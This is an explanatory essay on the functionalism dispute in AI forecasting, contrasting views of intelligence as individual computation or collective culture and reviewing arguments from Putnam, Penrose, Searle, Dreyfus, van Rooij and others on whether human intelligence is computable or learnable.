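# Is intelligence computation in single minds or a product of collectives? The functionalism dispute in AI forecasting and safety

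## What is the disagreement about?

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what intelligence is and where it is located. Some hold that intelligence is computation, so a machine that carries out the right computations could match a human mind, and a faster or larger machine could surpass it. Others hold that most human intelligence lies outside the single brain, in language, tools, institutions, online networks and other people, so one machine and one mind are the wrong things to compare. The two positions answer different questions, although they often appear in print as rivals, and a person can hold both without contradiction, as some prominent people do.

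### Bach and Leahy, June 2023

In June 2023 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) released a debate, *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk* (2023). Bach is a cognitive scientist and AI researcher. Leahy was then running Conjecture, a company that worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. According to the show's written summary, Bach argued that general intelligence emerges from civilisation rather than from individuals, because biology limits each human too much for anyone to get far alone. The wording is the summary writer's, but Bach had made much the same claim in December 2018 in *The Ghost in the Machine*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Germany. He told the audience that intelligence is "beyond the grasp of a single individual". His example was Turing-complete languages, programming languages that can express any computation.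 He said nobody could work these out alone, because doing so takes an intellectual tradition of at least a few hundred years.

In Bach's version of the claim, civilisations rank above individuals, but individuals often rank above groups and whole generations. He suspects that the forces that lead groups to consensus differ from those that make people search for truth. He therefore gives the credit to a long tradition of thinkers who build on each other, and hardly any to committees or crowds. The word "collective" covers traditions, committees and crowds, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

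Leahy, who warns that AI could end in human extinction, did not oppose this idea. According to a viewer's list of timed quotations under MLST's video of the debate, he complained that most people "really underestimate how much of intelligence is not in the brain". He went on to place it in social networks, tools, culture and the environment. He had developed the idea at length five months earlier in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023). He said there that a human brain is roughly a chimpanzee brain with more of everything, and that the real difference is that humans have memes, in the original sense of ideas that pass from person to person and evolve. He pointed to a long stretch of prehistory in which people with modern anatomy made hand axes and little else, followed by a burst of art and new tools with no visible change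 in the skeletons. Leahy called this "wild speculation", but he drew from it the alarming conclusion that ability can rise sharply while the hardware stays the same.

The two men disagreed about the danger. Leahy argued that the default outcome is ruin for any species that fails to coordinate, and that people can still steer away from it. Bach thought that regulation could not stop AI progress. In a follow-up interview the same year, The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, he called a good outcome likely, though hard to predict, and said that human civilisation was on course to collapse even without AI. Despite his emphasis on civilisation, he said in the debate that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do, would very likely arrive within his lifetime and "quite possibly very soon". Two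 speakers prove little about everyone else, but their exchange rules out a simple split in which believers in the collective mind are relaxed about AI and believers in computation are afraid of it.

### Functionalism, and what an abacus has to do with it

Functionalism is the philosophical theory behind the claim that machines could think. It defines a mental state by what it does (its causes, its effects and its links to other states), whatever material it consists of. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the theory its modern form in the 1960s. "Minds and Machines" (1960) compared mental states to the states of a Turing machine, the idealised computer that Alan Turing had described in 1936. An engineer can specify such a machine completely by listing which inputs lead to which states and outputs, without saying what the machine is made of. "Psychological Predicates" (1967) turned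 the comparison into an argument about pain. If pain were one particular physical state of the brain, a mammal, a reptile and an octopus would all have to be in that state whenever they hurt. Putnam found this very unlikely, given how much their brains differ. He thought it more plausible that pain plays the same role in each animal, in that injury brings it on and it makes the animal protect itself and avoid the cause. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisability" for the same function occurring in different materials. Putnam had given the theory up by the late 1980s, but it remains the usual starting point.

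Arithmetic gives a simple example of the idea. To add 27 and 48, one adds the units to get 15, keeps the 5 and carries a 1 to the tens. On an abacus, the carried 1 is a bead that the user slides along the next rod, while in an electronic calculator it is a voltage on a wire. The bead and the voltage have almost nothing physical in common, but both count as "carrying the one" because they have the same cause (a column that came to ten or more) and the same effect (one extra in the next column). People generally accept that the calculator really adds, just as the abacus does, rather than merely imitating addition.

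Someone in the year 1600 who understood this could have correctly concluded that an adding machine was possible, but could not have worked out from the principle alone when one would be built. Blaise Pascal built a mechanical adder in the 1640s, and pocket electronic calculators reached the shops in the early 1970s. The timing depended on gears, transistors, manufacturing cost and demand. Addition was also an easy case because people already knew exactly which function they wanted to build, whereas nobody can write down the function for most of human thinking. A functionalist can therefore believe that machine minds are possible while expecting them next year, in three centuries or, if the engineering proves too hard, never.

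AI debates rely more on a narrower thesis, the computational view. It holds that the functions that make up cognition are computations, so a suitable computer could carry them out. A function is computable if a Turing machine could work it out step by step, given unlimited time and memory. In his 2018 talk, Bach argues that only the constructive part of mathematics, the part that can be carried out in steps, can run on anything at all. A mind evidently runs on something, so he concludes that it is a computational machine. The argument's weak spot is its undefended assumption that nature performs only computable steps, which a critic of the computational view can deny.

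A functionalist need not accept the computational view. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to assess consciousness in AI, sets out five levels at which one might describe what a system does, only one of which is computational. Others include the physical pattern of cause and effect inside the system, the living organism as a whole, and the organism together with its environment. A theorist who thinks this last level is the one that matters still defines minds by function, but the function now includes things outside the body, so functionalism alone doesn't settle where thinking happens.

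To predict what AI will be able to do in five years, forecasters also need only a weaker claim than functionalism, that a computer can produce the relevant performance. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer could give perfect answers by following rules for manipulating Chinese characters and still understand nothing. Even if he was right, a machine could design drugs or break into networks without understanding anything. Bach makes a related observation in the description of his 2023 talk *Synthetic Sentience*, which says that current models match many human abilities by predicting text but work very differently from human minds. For a philosopher, that difference may decide whether the models have mental states, but forecasters don't need to settle that question.

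### Two questions, four combinations

One question is what kind of process cognition is, and in particular whether it is computable. The other is whether cognition takes place in individuals or in larger systems of people, tools and institutions. On the individual view, a single system can have the intelligence that matters for forecasts, regardless of what it learned from others. On the collective view, intelligence belongs mainly to the larger systems, and a brain or an AI model is one part of them.

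Whether minds compute and where useful ideas come from are separate questions that are easily confused. *What Makes Us Smart* (2023), a review from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's research group at Harvard, addresses the second. It traces human brilliance to the sharing of information in communities over generations, not to "innate brainpower or raw computational capacities". This claim is compatible with every brain in those communities being a computer in the strictest sense.

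Two answers to each question give four combinations. The pairing of "computable" with "individual" has the longest history in AI forecasting. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass the intellectual activities of any man, however clever, and would then design still better machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known writer on AI risk, also belongs in this group. In a long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, he argued that a single self-improving AI could pull far ahead of everyone else. Both positions are compatible with people learning from each other.

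Leahy is harder to place. His account of human ability is thoroughly cultural, yet in the Future of Life Institute interview he defines AGI by what one system could do. Faced with the problem of how proteins fold, it would invent AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts protein shapes. The real AlphaFold came from a team of researchers, who relied on a public archive of protein structures that biologists had filled over decades. Leahy can consistently recognize the archive's importance and still expect one machine to do the inventing, because the view that human intelligence grew out of culture leaves open whether a machine could absorb that culture and carry on alone.

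Bach most clearly combines "computable" with "collective", stating both views within ten minutes of each other in his 2018 talk. The classic academic example is Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who described the navigation team of a US Navy ship as a single computing system in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Some writers on AI safety also hold both views. *Limits to Learning*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, accuses alignment researchers of neglecting Henrich's work and objects to treating intelligence as an inherent property of an individual. It also argues that data limits intelligence whatever the substrate, which is a functionalist claim. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, leans the same way in *What is Intelligence?* (2025), where he describes a coming symbiosis between people and AI, though this is a weaker claim than saying that thinking is already collective.

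The physicist Roger Penrose holds that intelligence is not computable and that it belongs to individual minds. He argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that mathematical understanding goes beyond anything an algorithm can do, and he looks for its source in the physics of the brain.

The remaining combination, "not computable" and "collective", has no equally clear advocate. Harry Halpin, a computer scientist and philosopher of the web, criticizes AI research for assuming that intelligence belongs to an autonomous individual, but his criticism is compatible with either answer about computation. The sociologist Harry Collins perhaps comes nearest. He holds that much human know-how belongs to social groups, and that a computer cannot pick it up without taking part in society. This raises doubts about how a machine would acquire the knowledge, but it doesn't prove that no computation could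 embody it.

The collective answer also has more than one meaning. It can mean that human abilities originate in culture, that people at work still depend on tools and colleagues, or that thinking itself takes place partly outside the head. The claim about origins is the easiest to reconcile with a powerful single machine, because developers can train a model on what culture has written down. Michael Muthukrishna, a psychologist who works on what he calls the collective brain, argues in Fortune (2026) that language models such as Claude and ChatGPT are the most powerful tools yet built for accessing its stored knowledge. He presents this as good news for companies that want their staff to share ideas. A forecaster like Leahy could read the same claim as a description of how one system might come to hold knowledge that was once spread across a civilisation.

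### What counts as intelligence

Some of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. Bach defines it as the ability to make models of things, and distinguishes it from being smart (reaching one's goals) and being wise (picking the right ones). On that definition, it is hard to deny that a civilisation is more intelligent than a person, since no individual could have produced modern physics alone. If intelligence means success in reaching goals, the comparison seems less certain. According to the viewer's quotations from the MLST debate, Bach himself compared civilisation to an irresponsible child with no sense of duty to its own survival.

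The useful meaning of intelligence for forecasting is the practical one, the ability to solve problems across many settings. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, define it more carefully as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. Intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. But in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), they deny that minds can be ranked on a single scale of this capacity. An overall score would require giving a weight to every kind of task, and the weights would be arbitrary. A different, equally sensible set of weights would produce a different ranking, and no fact determines which set is right. Humans are also a poor yardstick because their own pattern of strengths is peculiar. They are very good at seeing and at grasping objects,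 but they have tiny working memories.

The two philosophers expect "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some tasks with surprising failures at others, rather than a steady climb from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence. They conclude that a ridiculous mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not show that humans lack it. Nor is a high IQ score evidence enough that a system has broad ability. Agüera y Arcas would accept at least the point about mistakes. He told the Poggio Lab at MIT that current models are "jagged", but that they outperform him at so many things that he finds it confusing when colleagues deny them general intelligence.

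The argument against a single scale is persuasive, but it doesn't apply when one system outperforms another at every task considered, because then every choice of weights gives the same ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this is unlikely to happen between AI and humans as long as the two differ in architecture, but that is a prediction about engineering and could turn out wrong. Much of what people fear from AI also doesn't require it to outperform humans at everything. A system that is very good at writing software and persuading people, but unable to fold laundry, could still do a great deal of damage.

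Their argument is stronger against the phrase "human-level". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) they quote, marks two points on his scale, one for parity with a human being and one for parity with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity. On the collective view, most of human capability lies between those points, because a person without language, schooling, tools or colleagues is a weak competitor, and a person who has them is drawing on the abilities of many other people.

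Consciousness, the capacity to have experiences, is a separate matter. Much of the philosophical dispute over functionalism concerns experience, as Putnam's choice of pain as an example suggests. Some opponents doubt only that a computer could feel anything, and accept that it could plan or prove theorems. Chandaria and colleagues hold that consciousness and intelligence are independent in principle, though they find that many of the features theorists treat as signs of consciousness are also needed for general intelligence. Their illustrative estimates for current language models range from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on which theory one trusts and how one reads the evidence, and they warn against treating that range as a measurement. Consciousness bears on what people might owe to an AI system, but forecasts of how powerful or dangerous the system will become depend on what it can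 do. A chess program wins whether or not it has experiences, and a system that could take over a power grid would be equally dangerous with or without them.

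## Is any part of human intelligence beyond computation?

A task can be beyond a computer because no step-by-step procedure for it exists, which makes it uncomputable, or because any procedure would need more time and memory than anyone will ever have, which makes it intractable. Most of the older objections to machine intelligence claim that some human ability is uncomputable. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) instead grants that minds compute and argues that building one by learning from data is intractable. Either obstacle would stop an engineer, but the two claims need different evidence.

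### What a Turing machine can and cannot do

Turing's machine is a simplified model of a person calculating with pencil and paper. It has a tape of squares, as long as the job requires, and each square holds one symbol or a blank. A head reads one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states, and a fixed table lists, for each combination of state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. To add 1 to a binary number, for example, the head starts at the right-hand digit and moves left, changing each 1 to a 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank. It writes a 1 there and stops. Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other if its tape carries a description of that machine. A modern computer is a universal machine with finite memory.

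There are well-defined problems that no Turing machine can solve. The most famous is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Running the program settles the question only if it stops. Turing proved in 1936, in slightly different terms, that no method works for every program and input.

Suppose a program H takes the text of any program and any input, and always correctly prints whether that program "stops" or "runs forever" on that input. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D. D takes the text of a program P and uses H to find out what P does when given its own text as input. If H prints "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops at once. Now suppose D is given its own text. If D stops, H must have printed "runs forever", which was wrong. If D runs forever, H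 must have printed "stops", which was also wrong. So H cannot exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal proof because, in a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, D differs from each row at the square on the diagonal, where that row's program is given its own text.

Nobody has shown that people can do better than computers at determining whether a program will ever stop. A short program can search for whole numbers that violate Fermat's last theorem and stop if it finds any. Mathematicians needed more than 350 years to establish that this program would run forever, which follows from Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem in the 1990s.

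The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can work out anything that a person with unlimited paper and patience could work out by following a definite method. It has no proof, because "definite method" is an informal idea. The evidence for it is that very different attempts to make the idea precise have led to the same result. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Turing proved his machines compute exactly the same functions as the lambda calculus, a system devised by the American logician Alonzo Church, and that later definitions also proved equivalent.

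The Church-Turing thesis covers only what people can compute by following a method, which leaves out most of what a brain or a waterfall does. The physical Church-Turing thesis goes further and holds that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process as precisely as one likes. This is a claim about nature and could be false. Quantum computers are not a counterexample, because an ordinary computer can simulate them, though perhaps very slowly. The mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards came closer to one when they found differential equations whose exact solutions no digital computer can produce, including the ordinary wave equation with specially chosen starting conditions. Campero and colleagues leave open whether brains make use of anything similar. It seems unlikely, because the examples depend on infinitely fine detail, which the random motion of molecules in a warm brain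 would probably destroy.

### From brains to programs

Bach's argument of 2018 assumed that nature performs only computable steps. A more cautious argument for the computational view, limited to behaviour, needs less:

1. The brain is a physical system, and together with the rest of the body it produces people's intelligent behaviour.
2. A computer can simulate physical processes of that kind closely enough to reproduce the behaviour.
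3. A system that runs the right computation, with suitable inputs and outputs, behaves intelligently.

If all of this is true, some program would make a computer behave as intelligently as a person. Dualists deny that the brain and body are enough. The neuroscientist John Eccles and the philosopher Karl Popper, for instance, argued in 1977 that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. Penrose accepts that the brain is physical but denies that a computer could simulate the physics that matters. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that anyone could write an adequate mathematical model of something so complex. Searle can accept the whole argument, because its conclusion concerns only behaviour. So can van Rooij and colleagues, who argue that such a program may exist but that nobody could find it.

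The claim that such a program exists in principle is very hard to deny. A person lives for a limited time and can tell apart only a limited number of sights and sounds. A finite table could therefore list a suitable response to every possible history of experience in a human lifetime, and every finite table is computable, whatever physics produced its entries. The table would be far too large to fit in the observable universe, but its possibility in principle means that strange physics in the brain could not, by itself, make a human lifetime's behaviour uncomputable. An argument for uncomputability has to concern an idealised, unlimited ability, and mathematics is the obvious candidate.

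### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas published the best-known argument of this kind in 1961, and Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* and at greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a machine could apply. For any such system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence, G, that amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its denial, then it cannot prove G, so G is true. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this sort cannot prove its own consistency.

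Suppose a program captured everything a mathematician could ever prove. The program would be a formal system with its own sentence G, which it could not prove. The mathematician, who understands Gödel's proof, can see that G is true, so the program has not captured everything the mathematician can prove. Since the same reasoning works against any other program, Lucas and Penrose conclude that human mathematical insight is not computation.

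The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true if the system is consistent, and the program can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that the system is consistent. But this system is a complete description of the mathematician's own reasoning, which might run to billions of lines, and nobody can verify its consistency by introspection. Putnam made this reply in "Minds and Machines" in 1960, before Lucas had published. Feeling sure that a system is consistent isn't enough, either. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, trusted his axioms until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction.

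Penrose saw the difficulty and narrowed his conclusion in the later book, arguing that mathematicians do not use any procedure they could know to be sound. They could still be using a sound procedure that they could never recognise as sound, or one that sometimes makes mistakes. He finds both implausible, partly because an incomprehensible procedure for advanced mathematics would not have helped our ancestors survive or reproduce. But selection could have favoured general abilities that also work for mathematics, and mathematicians do make mistakes. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the more cautious conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems it can never solve.

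Penrose also has to posit a new, non-computable physical process, because ordinary quantum mechanics is computable. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that it occurs in microtubules, protein tubes inside nerve cells. Most physicists and neuroscientists remain unpersuaded. Even if Penrose were right, the gap he describes would matter little for forecasts, because a machine that cannot prove its own sentence G can still prove an enormous number of other things.

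### An ideal that no machine can reach

Gödel's theorem limits what a formal reasoner can prove. A similar limit applies to learning, and here the ideal has an exact formula. In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff asked how one should predict the next item in a sequence when any computable pattern at all might lie behind it. His answer was to consider every program that could have produced the data so far and to give shorter programs more weight. For a string of bits x, the formula is

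M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum covers every program p that makes a universal Turing machine print output starting with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. The programs use a coding that keeps the total from exceeding 1. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one millionth. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). After 0101010101, a short program that repeats "01" outweighs a longer one that prints the same ten digits and then switches to all 1s, so the method assigns a higher probability to the repetition continuing.

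Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), treats Solomonoff induction as a complete theoretical solution to learning given infinite computing resources, which no computer has. Calculating M(x), the probability it assigns to a string x, exactly would require knowing which programs ever print x. Some programs run forever without printing it, and telling these apart from slow programs would amount to solving the halting problem. Running more programs for longer gives an estimate that rises towards M(x), but there is no general way to calculate how far below M(x) it still is.

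The fact that the best possible learner is uncomputable does not show that machines cannot be intelligent, since people are intelligent and also fall far short of that ideal. Every existing AI system is computable by construction, and a person is computable too if a computer can simulate a brain. Forecasters have to compare these two kinds of reasoner. The ideal learner also has computable variants. Leike's thesis describes one that uses an automated theorem prover to find the provably best strategy among programs below a fixed length that answer within a fixed time. It is still hopelessly slow, but the obstacle is now tractability, the amount of computing required, rather than computability.

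### The Chinese room

Searle granted that a program could produce perfect behaviour. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese writing. He looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rulebook prescribes and passes them back. The people outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands none of the messages. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

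A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and paper, might understand Chinese even though he does not. This resembles the collective view, since it attributes to the whole an ability that none of its parts has alone. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply insist that his memory would then contain a second system that does understand. Searle thought this absurd, and neither side has a test that could settle the disagreement.

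Others propose putting the program in a robot, so that its symbols have causes in the world. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Searle's answer that a camera merely supplies more symbols. Following recent work by Alexander Lerchner, they point out that sensors turn light and pressure into numbers, the program handles only those numbers, and motors turn numbers back into movement. That is accurate, but the human visual cortex similarly receives no light, only nerve impulses that began in the eyes. Bishop and Nasuto therefore need another difference between brains and computers, and they find it in metabolism and the way living things organise themselves. They leave open whether an artificial system with the right physical organisation could be conscious.

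Searle also remarked that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Wetness is a physical effect, but a simulated calculator still gives the right sum, and a simulated mathematician's proof is still a proof. Many of the products of intelligence that forecasters care about are like sums and proofs in this respect, whatever understanding turns out to be. Since Searle stipulates that his Chinese room gives perfect answers, the thought experiment cannot show that a computer would fail to give them. He also never held that only living things could think. Bishop and Nasuto quote his view that "only a machine could think", provided that the machine has causal powers equal to those of a brain.

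### Skill, common sense and complex systems

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that computers would produce intelligent behaviour. He attacked the AI research of his day in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and then in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). AI programs at the time applied explicit rules to stored facts, and Dreyfus argued that skilled people do not work like this. A chess master sees a promising move at once, and an experienced driver does not consult a list of facts about roads. He thought that common sense depends on having a body and living among other people. He also thought that no one could finish writing it down, because each fact would require further facts to determine when it is relevant.

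Dreyfus's record is mixed. He reported in 1965 that a ten-year-old had beaten a well-known chess program, but two years later a new program, Mac Hack, beat him. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching through enormous numbers of positions, an approach Dreyfus had expected little from. He was mostly right about common sense, since decades of work on hand-written facts never gave computers a general grasp of everyday life. The systems that eventually coped with ordinary language were neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numerical settings, without anyone writing in rules about restaurants or roads. This fits Dreyfus's account of skill rather well, but a neural network still runs on a digital computer as a long series of multiplications and additions, so a skill can be computation even if it uses no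 explicit rules about its subject.

In 1988, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart doubted that a neural network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and emotions and had a humanlike body. Language models have no such body, and in 2026 they converse on almost any subject, write software and prove theorems. The brothers' doubts have held up better on physical skill, where progress in handling unfamiliar objects has been slower than progress with text.

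Landgrebe and Smith give a mathematical version of the objection in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025). They argue that the brain is a complex system whose parts keep changing and whose future depends on its whole history. Physicists can predict a planet's orbit from equations, but nobody has equations that predict a system like this in detail, and Landgrebe and Smith believe nobody ever will. They think machine learning can't solve the problem because it needs training examples that are representative of what comes later, and human conversation keeps producing situations unlike any earlier sample. Campero and colleagues summarise Landgrebe and Smith's related argument that consciousness depends on chaotic interaction between brain, body and surroundings. Engineers design digital computers to suppress chaotic effects.

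But an unpredictable process can be computable. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) cites Rule 30, a pattern that grows row by row from black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and its two neighbours' colours. The rule fits on one line, yet nobody knows a real shortcut to the millionth row without working through the rows before it. Weather is also hard to predict, because small errors grow. A forecaster's model cannot predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but it can produce quite realistic weather for Paris. Similarly, to act intelligently, a machine has to behave like some competent person, but it does not have to reproduce a particular person's next thought.

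The book's first edition makes specific predictions, with chapters on why machines will not master human language or social interaction. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a version of Turing's test in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program, then decided which was the person. When the language model GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a humanlike character, judges picked it as the person 73% of the time. Five minutes is short, but models have since done well on problems where their training examples gave little guidance. In October 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic found algorithms that a widely used hypothesis had ruled out, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning systems fail on problems unlike those they were trained on.

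If the prediction about language concerns performance, it has therefore fared badly. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that mastery requires intentions and real understanding, but that would turn a testable forecast into something close to Searle's argument. Social interaction is harder to judge because a short chat reveals little about how a machine would handle a difficult negotiation or a friendship over many years.

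### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij and colleagues object to the inference that, because cognition may be computation, engineers will soon rebuild it. They support the objection with a theorem about a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr Ingenia can draw samples at will, free of errors and bias, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, even one not yet invented, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. The situations are strings of up to n bits, and the program must fit within a fixed length.

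Success requires very little. If people might respond to a situation in 5 out of 100 possible ways, a program that chose at random would be right 5% of the time. Dr Ingenia's program has to beat chance by a margin that may shrink as situations become more complex, though no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d. The method need not work every time, as long as its chance of success stays above a similar limit. In symbols, A(s) is the program's behaviour in situation s, B(s) is the set of behaviours that people might show there, B is the set of all behaviours and ε(n) is the margin:

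Pr[A(s) ∈ B(s)] ≥ |B(s)|/|B| + ε(n)

The "Ingenia Theorem" is that this task is intractable. The proof works by reduction, showing that a fast solution to the task would give a fast solution to another problem already known to be hard. That problem is called Perfect-vs-Chance. One receives samples that each pair a string with a single bit, and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts the bit perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that deciding which is true is NP-hard. If a fast method for Dr Ingenia's task existed, one could feed it these samples as if they were situations and behaviours, test the resulting program on fresh samples, repeat several times and keep the best result. If the best program beat chance, the promise implies that a perfect predictor exists. A fast learner would therefore solve an NP-hard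 problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like only until someone tests it hard enough. They apply this to attempts to reproduce substantial parts of cognition, such as language and reasoning, as well as the whole.

Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof does not match its informal description. The description says the samples come from human behaviour, but the proof allows any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including a cryptographic scrambling function that nobody would expect a learner to crack. The theorem therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every source of this kind, which computer scientists have known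 since the 1980s. Human behaviour is a much narrower target with a great deal of structure, such as the rules that chess players follow.

Guerzhoy illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to test image recognition. Every step still works, so the proof would imply that no machine could feasibly learn to label those photographs, although a neural network did so in 2012. One could even use it to "prove" that learning to separate dark pictures from bright ones is intractable.

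Repairing the theorem would require defining human-like behaviour mathematically and then proving that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. The proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Image networks, for example, succeed partly because their design suits the structure of natural images. A defender of the theorem might point out that people can carry out complicated algorithms, whose results may be very hard to learn from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people often need pen and paper to do this, and that learning may become easier if the training data include the written steps.

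This rebuttal defeats the theorem as a statement about human cognition. It does not show that learning such behaviour is feasible, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does. Van Rooij and colleagues are also right that "possible in principle" is a much weaker claim than "inevitable and soon". But even a repaired theorem would concern only resemblance to people, and a machine could outperform every person at designing drugs without resembling any of them.

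### NP-hard does not mean exponential

Van Rooij and colleagues also conclude more from NP-hardness than it supports. They write that scaling up to situations of real-world complexity must consume an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows like some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. If P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

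That still allows algorithms that are much faster than exponential time. For n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^301 steps, too many for any computer to finish. One that takes 2^√n steps also grows faster than any polynomial in the long run, but for n = 1,000 it needs only about 3 billion steps, which a laptop can run in seconds.

To get from "not polynomial" to "exponential", computer scientists also assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed ε greater than zero, no algorithm could solve the problem in fewer than 2^(εn) steps. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October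 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2^(O(n · log log n / √log n)). The exponent grows almost as fast as n, but it eventually falls below every fixed fraction of n.

Even while the hypothesis stood, a problem's NP-hardness alone did not imply that solving it takes exponential time. Translating 3-SAT into another problem can make the input longer, which weakens the lower bound on running time. Translating it into planar 3-SAT, a version whose diagram can be drawn without crossing lines, squares the input size, so the hypothesis ruled out only algorithms substantially faster than 2^√n.

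For practical purposes, the refutation changes almost nothing. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every combination on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), no algorithm of Anthropic's type gains anything below about 2^6000 variables. The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. Not every hard problem becomes easier in theory, either. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems whose solutions must form a single connected network, where the natural translation into 3-SAT adds enough variables to cancel the saving. P versus NP remains open. Brunner and colleagues propose falling back on a weaker hypothesis from 1990 that is consistent with the new algorithms. It rules out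 running times of 2^(L^(1−ε)) for inputs of length L and any fixed ε above zero.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* stresses that a bound on long-run growth carries no information about any particular input size. The same caution applies to the Ingenia Theorem, because people deal with situations of limited size. The general satisfiability problem is NP-hard, but chip designers routinely use programs that solve instances with millions of variables, because formulas from real designs have regularities that the programs exploit. Whether human behaviour has similarly exploitable regularities is an empirical question that no theorem has answered.

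## Can thinking take place partly in tools?

Most people need pen and paper to multiply 4,827 by 396. The paper holds the intermediate results, and each remaining step is a sum that a child could do. In *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) proposed that the thinking itself takes place partly on the paper, a stranger view than the seemingly natural one that a mind is using a tool. Their thesis, which philosophers call extended cognition, is the most carefully argued version of the idea that intelligence lies partly outside the brain, and it depends heavily on functionalism.

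### Tetris and the parity principle

In the computer game Tetris, the player turns falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Clark and Chalmers describe three people who have to judge whether a shape would fit. The first can only turn it in her imagination. The second can do that or press a button that turns the image on the screen. The third, in a science-fiction future, has a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer does. Most readers will probably count the implant's work as part of that person's thinking. But the computer performs the same computation when someone presses the button, and the only difference is that the computer is outside the skull. Clark and Chalmers argue that anyone who treats this difference as decisive is assuming that thinking happens only inside the skull, which is the point in dispute.

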